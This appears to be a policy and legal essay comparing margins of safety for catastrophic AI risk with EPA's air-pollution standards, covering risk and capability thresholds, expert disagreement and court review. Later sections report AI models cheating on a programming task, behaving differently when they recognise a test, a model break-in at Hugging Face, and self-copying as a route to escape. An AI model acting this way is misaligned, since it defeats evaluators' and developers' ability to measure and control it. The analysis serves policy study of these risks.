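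### Why the limits are set on capabilities

In AI governance, a risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm above which a company must not develop or release a system, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to 50 deaths. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for further safeguards once a model has it, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

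*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds. Companies that had defined which systems were too dangerous to release had done so by capability. The European code and the American state laws have since built on that practice.

Capabilities are much easier to test than risk. A company can give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. To estimate the risk, it also has to know how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, how often the safeguards would fail and how well the victims could defend themselves.

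A company can also set a numerical margin below a capability threshold. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models each time "effective compute", a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind a model, grew fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model was less likely to become dangerous unnoticed.

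That is a sensible way to choose the size of a margin, and outsiders can follow the reasoning. But Anthropic measured the buffer from a capability it had designated as dangerous. The buffer could give early warning that a model was approaching that capability, but it could not show how much harm would follow if the model reached it.

### Working back from an acceptable risk

A capability threshold would have a firmer basis if a company derived it from a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung described two ways to use a risk threshold: directly, by comparing it with an estimate of a model's risk, or indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. They recommended the indirect use for now, with companies basing their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were not reliable enough. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

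AI safety rules could borrow figures from other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of a one in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be damaged. Aviation regulators expect any single failure condition that would bring down an airliner to have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight.

Suppose a regulator borrowed the nuclear figure and allowed each AI model a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a biological attack that killed more than 50 people. A company estimates that 1,000 people a year will try to use its model for such an attack, that its safeguards will stop 99% of them, and that each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding because of the model's help:

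1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01, or 1 in 100 a year

That is a hundred times the limit. The company could meet it by improving its safeguards until they stopped 99.99% of attempts. Or it could work backwards and find how much help the model may give if ten people a year get past the safeguards:

0.0001 ÷ 10 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per person

The company would then look for a capability test that showed when a model gave more help than that. This is the indirect method, and its great advantage is that outsiders can see how much risk the company accepts and every assumption that connects that risk to the test.

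But the answer depends heavily on guesses. If only 10 people a year tried to misuse the model, the original safeguards would already meet the limit exactly:

10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year

Nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers, and a company eager to release its model has an incentive to prefer a lower estimate. Aircraft engineers can test parts until they break and draw on records from many millions of flights, but AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes. A safeguard that worked last month may also fail once attackers learn to defeat it.

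The meaning of the borrowed figures also depends on the unit they apply to. Nuclear regulators count risk per reactor and aviation regulators per hour of flight, but an AI limit could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If 50 models each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 200 a year. EPA's benzene figure and the nuclear guideline are both 1 in 10,000, but EPA's figure describes one person's chance of cancer over a lifetime.

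Severity is another difficulty. An airliner carries a few hundred people, so regulators have a rough upper bound on the deaths from one crash. A biological attack or an AI system that escaped human control might kill 50 people or many millions. A single limit on the probability of more than 50 deaths would treat these outcomes alike, so a regulator would need several limits, with much lower probabilities for the worst disasters, for which companies also have the least evidence.

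These objections count more against using a numerical estimate as the only test for release than against stating a numerical limit. A company that calls a risk "low" has to make similar guesses about attackers and safeguards, but it can leave them unstated. With a stated limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator could require companies to aim for 1 in 100,000, a tenfold safety margin. In the example, though, changing the guess about the number of attackers changed the estimated risk a hundredfold, so a tenfold margin would not have covered the error.

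## Does catastrophic AI risk pose the same problem?

A legislature that demanded a margin of safety against AI disasters would face much of the difficulty EPA has had since 1970. Legal scholars seem to have written little about the comparison. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) observed that legal scholarship had so far contributed little to the debate over regulating AI as a technology. Other work looks to older industries. Kolt (2024) contrasts AI developers with civil engineers, for whom safety is part of building a bridge, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws lessons from the Industrial Revolution. But engineers can load a bridge part or a boiler until it breaks, so they have a known limit from which to measure a margin. Ozone and fine particles are a closer comparison because they have no known safe threshold,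 though this is an argument by analogy, not a settled legal view.

### What the two problems share

Nobody has proved that any useful level of AI capability is free of risk. A model that shows no dangerous biology skills in any test might still help someone attack a power grid, and a company cannot rule out abilities it never tested. A stricter limit therefore always seems safer, just as 8 µg/m³ seems safer than 9, and following this reasoning to its end would mean banning AI.

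Anyone who stops short of a ban has decided to accept some risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's capability thresholds each worked as an "implicit risk tolerance", although the developer had not defined the "severe harm" it was trying to avoid. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. No discovery in biology or computer science could answer that question. The paper also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of about 10–25% and kept building. Their decision to continue is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable, because their companies would profit from success while everyone would share in the disaster.

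Congress barred EPA from considering cost, but a legislature writing an AI law could avoid that part of the problem by letting its regulator stop where further precautions cost more than they are worth.

### A threshold in an unknown place

AI risk may also have a real threshold. For example, someone might need help with four steps to make a dangerous virus and fail if any one goes wrong. A model that can help with only three adds little to the danger, but a model that can help with all four adds a great deal. Weakening a model that is already below that threshold does not make this kind of attack any less likely.

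If the threshold exists but nobody knows where it is, a margin does the job EPA gave it in 1979, when the agency called the ozone threshold "actually unknown". Say a regulator believes the threshold lies somewhere between scores of 50% and 90% on a test of laboratory skills, and thinks every score in that range equally likely:

| Highest score the regulator permits | Chance that a model with that score is past the threshold |
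|---|---|
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | None |

Lowering the limit from 60% to 50% removes the remaining danger, and lowering it further achieves nothing. With fine particles, if harm rises in proportion to exposure, each equal reduction saves the same number of lives. The AI regulator still has to decide whether a 25% chance is tolerable, but if it isn't, the regulator can stop lowering the limit at 50%.

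The threshold could blur, though, just as individual thresholds for particles blur when averaged over a population. A trained virologist might need help with one step and a beginner with all four, so a model that is useless to the beginner could still be dangerous if the virologist used it. Across many would-be attackers with different skills, the risk would rise gradually as models became more capable. The threshold could also move, because a new software tool might supply the missing fourth step a year after the regulator approved the model.

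A sharp threshold seems more plausible for loss of control. A model that cannot copy itself to another computer or keep running unnoticed can hardly escape its developer for long. The threshold depends on how well each developer secures its computers, but not on the skills of thousands of strangers.

Existing forecasts cannot show whether the risk jumps at a threshold or rises gradually as AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. These two estimates would be the same whether the risk jumped only when AI reached the virologists' score or had already risen to 0.9% when a model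 was halfway there.

### No deaths to count

EPA can estimate the harm from a microgram of fine particles because researchers compared deaths among millions of people exposed to different levels of them. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the new laws are meant to prevent, so nobody can observe how often one happens at each level of capability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. It notes that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

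For particles, EPA uses the average concentration in health studies as a substitute for a known safe level. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk lacks even that substitute, because no AI capability level has comparable evidence behind it.

Some researchers have tried to calculate the harm anyway. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which it equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability shows roughly how large an epidemic this implies:

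12,000 ÷ 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, reviewed the work and gave similar medians, though all their forecasts were highly uncertain. The result has the same form as a concentration-response curve, with more capability leading to more deaths, so it is possible to attach a figure to AI's harm. But the bioterrorism estimate depends on judgments about attacks that have not happened, whereas Di and colleagues analysed 22.6 million actual deaths. A second group of forecasters cannot check the estimate in the way that a Canadian cohort can check an American one.

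Regulators can still count smaller incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions another incident during the institute's own testing. A regulator could use a record of such incidents to see whether developers were getting better at containing their models. To estimate expected deaths from that record, the regulator would also need to know how many escapes to expect for each catastrophe.

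### Experts who disagree by a factor of a thousand

An agency with no deaths to count would have to rely heavily on expert opinion. A commentary in Lawfare defends this, arguing that experts are not pulling their estimates of extinction risk "from thin air". The experts may have good reasons for their estimates, but the estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

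Larger groups disagree too. Hadshar describes a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, about 170 times lower, and debating the question did not resolve their disagreement.

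A margin of safety that would be generous in most fields can be too small for disagreements of this size. In an invented case, three experts estimate the yearly chance that a new model will contribute to a disaster. The highest estimate is 1 in 100 and the lowest is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times smaller. The regulator accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 and adds a tenfold margin, so the company must bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000. It adds safeguards until the middle expert is satisfied, and all three agree that these remove 70% of the risk:

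| Expert | Risk before safeguards | Risk after safeguards | Compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 333 | Three times too high |
| Middle estimate | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times lower |
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 333,000 | 333 times lower |

If the first expert is right, the model is three times as dangerous as the regulator allows, even with the margin. If the third is right, the company did not need the extra safeguards.

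How the regulator combines the estimates matters as much as the margin. The three original estimates average about 1 in 290, mostly because of the highest one. That average is roughly ten times the middle estimate, so using the middle estimate instead would cancel the entire tenfold margin. EPA's choice between the average of the study means and the lowest mean also changed its answer, but only from 13.5 to 9.3 µg/m³.

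EPA's step from 9.3 to 9 µg/m³ was a margin of 3%. In the invented region of a million people, it would prevent about 17 deaths a year. The large cohort studies' estimates of the harm differ by a factor of only about four, so the true figure might be anywhere from 14 to 60. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a thousand, so the effect of tightening an AI limit by 3% would be far smaller than the uncertainty in those estimates.

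There is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates more than the highest. In *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the authors point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full calculation is:

overall risk = (chance the argument is sound × its estimate) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

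If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind the expert estimate of 1 in 100,000 is flawed, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the original estimate. The same doubt hardly changes the other expert's estimate of 1 in 100. Even a 1% chance that the model was perfectly safe would lower that risk only to 1 in 101. A regulator could reasonably lean towards the higher estimates for this reason, although the 1% figure is itself a guess.

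### Is a better hacker more dangerous than a better virologist?

AI capability has no single scale like the micrograms per cubic meter that EPA uses for fine particles. If one model scores 70% on a virology test and 20% on a hacking test, and another scores 30% and 60%, a regulator cannot rank them without deciding how much harm each kind of ability could do. Computing power can be measured with a single number, and California uses it to decide which developers its law covers, but a more efficient model can do more with less computing.

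The difference is smaller than it looks, because fine particles are also a mixture. EPA counts a microgram of diesel soot the same as a microgram of wildfire smoke toward its limit, though the two may not be equally harmful. A regulator could likewise set separate limits for hacking and virology and accept that each test combines skills of different importance. It would then have to choose a stopping point for each test and consider models with several abilities that are not alarming individually but might be together.

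Developers often avoid the question of total risk by measuring how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this "marginal risk" and finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance. If the baseline is the models already on the market, small increases can add up unnoticed. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. EPA's reference point for particles has also moved over time, but towards cleaner air.

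### One disaster or many separate deaths

At EPA's limit of 9 µg/m³, fine particles kill 504 people a year in the invented region. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills 5 million people gives nearly as many expected deaths, 500 a year, but the two risks would be very different to regulate.

The pollution deaths happen every year, so researchers can measure them and EPA can tighten a limit that proves too weak, as it has done twice for fine particles. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the AI disaster would have a 99% chance of not happening in a given century. If the true risk were ten times higher, that chance would still be 90%, so a regulator could learn very little from experience about which risk the country was running. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it would take about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000.

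A regulator who sets an AI limit too high may not get the chance to lower it, because the first serious error could be irreversible. This supports a wider margin of safety than the expected deaths alone would suggest.

But this argument can be taken too far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk appears infinite. Infinity multiplied by 1 in 100 or by 1 in a billion is still infinity, so a reckless release and a careful one would have the same expected harm, and the calculation would support only a ban.

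The paper's solution is a principle from British safety regulation, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company adds precautions until the cost of the next one would be out of proportion to the safety it adds, which gives the regulator a point at which to stop requiring more. On its own, though, the principle could permit a very dangerous model if no practicable precaution would make the model safe. British nuclear regulation deals with this by also setting limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI regulator that borrowed the principle would still need to set a maximum acceptable risk, however much it would cost companies to stay below it.

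### Models can recognise a test

AI models can often recognise a test, and they may act differently when they do. A faulty air monitor can also give wrong readings, but measuring particles does not change how they behave.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and asked each model to identify which kind each record was. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

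A model's recognising a test matters to a regulator only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is conflicting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task on which they could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small, took a couple of days and used one artificial task.

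OpenAI's researchers found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Six models handled safety-critical situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a test can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

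Anthropic's checks suggest that the effect is common in at least one recent model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the audit records, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

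A margin is hard to choose when the size and direction of the error are unknown. If an official test showed Fable 5.2 cheating 7% of the time and the true rate was 34%, the regulator would need a fivefold margin. For Fable 5.1, a margin of 8% would have been enough. Even a careful regulator who based the margin on Fable 5.1 would have set it far too low for Fable 5.2. By contrast, when an air monitor reads 5% too high, officials can correct it and expect the correction to hold next year.

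### An "adequate margin of safety" for AI

If Congress copied the language of section 109 into an AI law, an agency would have to limit the capabilities of released models to a level "requisite to protect the public from catastrophe" with "an adequate margin of safety", and the law would not mention cost. Under *Whitman*, the courts would probably accept this as an intelligible principle. The lawsuits would then be about whether the agency had explained why it chose that limit.

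Say the agency bars the release of any model that scores above 40% on a virology test. Developers want 50% and a safety group wants 30%. Judges applying the test they use for air standards could check whether the agency had:

- included evidence that models score higher once outsiders build better tools for them;
- explained why it trusted the middle expert estimate more than the highest;
- considered whether the models had recognised the test;
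- answered its scientific advisers if they recommended 30%.

If the agency failed on any of these, judges could send the limit back to it. They could not check whether the agency had accepted the right amount of risk, just as they cannot for particle pollution.

AI regulators would also have less evidence to rule out extreme choices. Judge Williams exaggerated when he complained that EPA's reasons would fit any limit between zero and the pollution levels of the London fog, because the health studies ruled out the weakest limits. His objection would be much closer to the truth for AI, where a careful agency could cite one respected expert for a ban and another for no limit at all.

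Congress could reduce this freedom by making the agency state the risk it accepts and show how it derived the test score from that risk. EPA did something like this for lead when it decided that air pollution should not lower children's IQ by more than two points. Judges still could not say whether 1 in 1,000 was the right risk, but they could follow the calculation and find an unexplained assumption about the number of attackers or the reliability of a safeguard.

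### The record and the committee

EPA must put its data in a public docket, but an AI agency could not always do so, because a published set of virology questions might help an attacker, and developers could train models on the answers. The agency would need a sealed part of the record, open to judges and each side's approved experts, and a public summary detailed enough for others to criticise. It should also have outside testers repeat the most important results, since developers would otherwise supply most of the evidence about their own products.

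The record should show each expert's estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure that would suit this purpose. Each expert first studies the same material and makes an estimate alone, with written reasons. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, each expert gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine the results. A court could then see whether the agency had quietly dropped the most worrying estimates. The procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, but the experts would still have no history of AI disasters on which to base their estimates.

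Finding the experts would be harder than it is for air. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes a general shortage of experts and a lack of people who understand both AI development and the fields where the harm would occur. A committee would have to combine specialists in biosecurity, computer security and model testing, none of whom could judge every step from a test score to a disaster. Many of the best qualified people also work for the developers. Workshop participants discussed using language models to simulate expert judgments, and some recent results were promising. A court should be wary of an agency that relied on AI systems in this way to estimate the danger of AI.

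The AI committee should also label which of its statements are scientific findings and which are policy advice, because CASAC's were mixed together in the ozone cases. It could report how likely it thinks a disaster is at a score of 40%, and separately report whether it would accept that likelihood.

### Could the agency wait five years?

EPA's five-year review cycle would be far too slow for testing AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study, most experts thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025. An agency that relied on those forecasts and planned its next review for 2030 would have missed a change it needed to know about.

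A longer review cycle makes more sense for the amount of risk the country accepts, because a better model does not make that figure obsolete. The agency could review it every five years and revise the capability limits whenever new test results required it, much as EPA may revise an air standard early. The agency would need firm triggers for these revisions, such as a model exceeding every earlier score on a dangerous task, because EPA has often missed even its legal deadlines.

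Judicial review would also have to be faster. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 9 µg/m³ limit 27 months after EPA published it, and AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period. The court usually leaves a weak air standard in force while EPA reconsiders it, but doing the same with a weak AI limit could cause permanent harm. If a developer published a dangerous model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) during the reconsideration, no later ruling could recall the copies.
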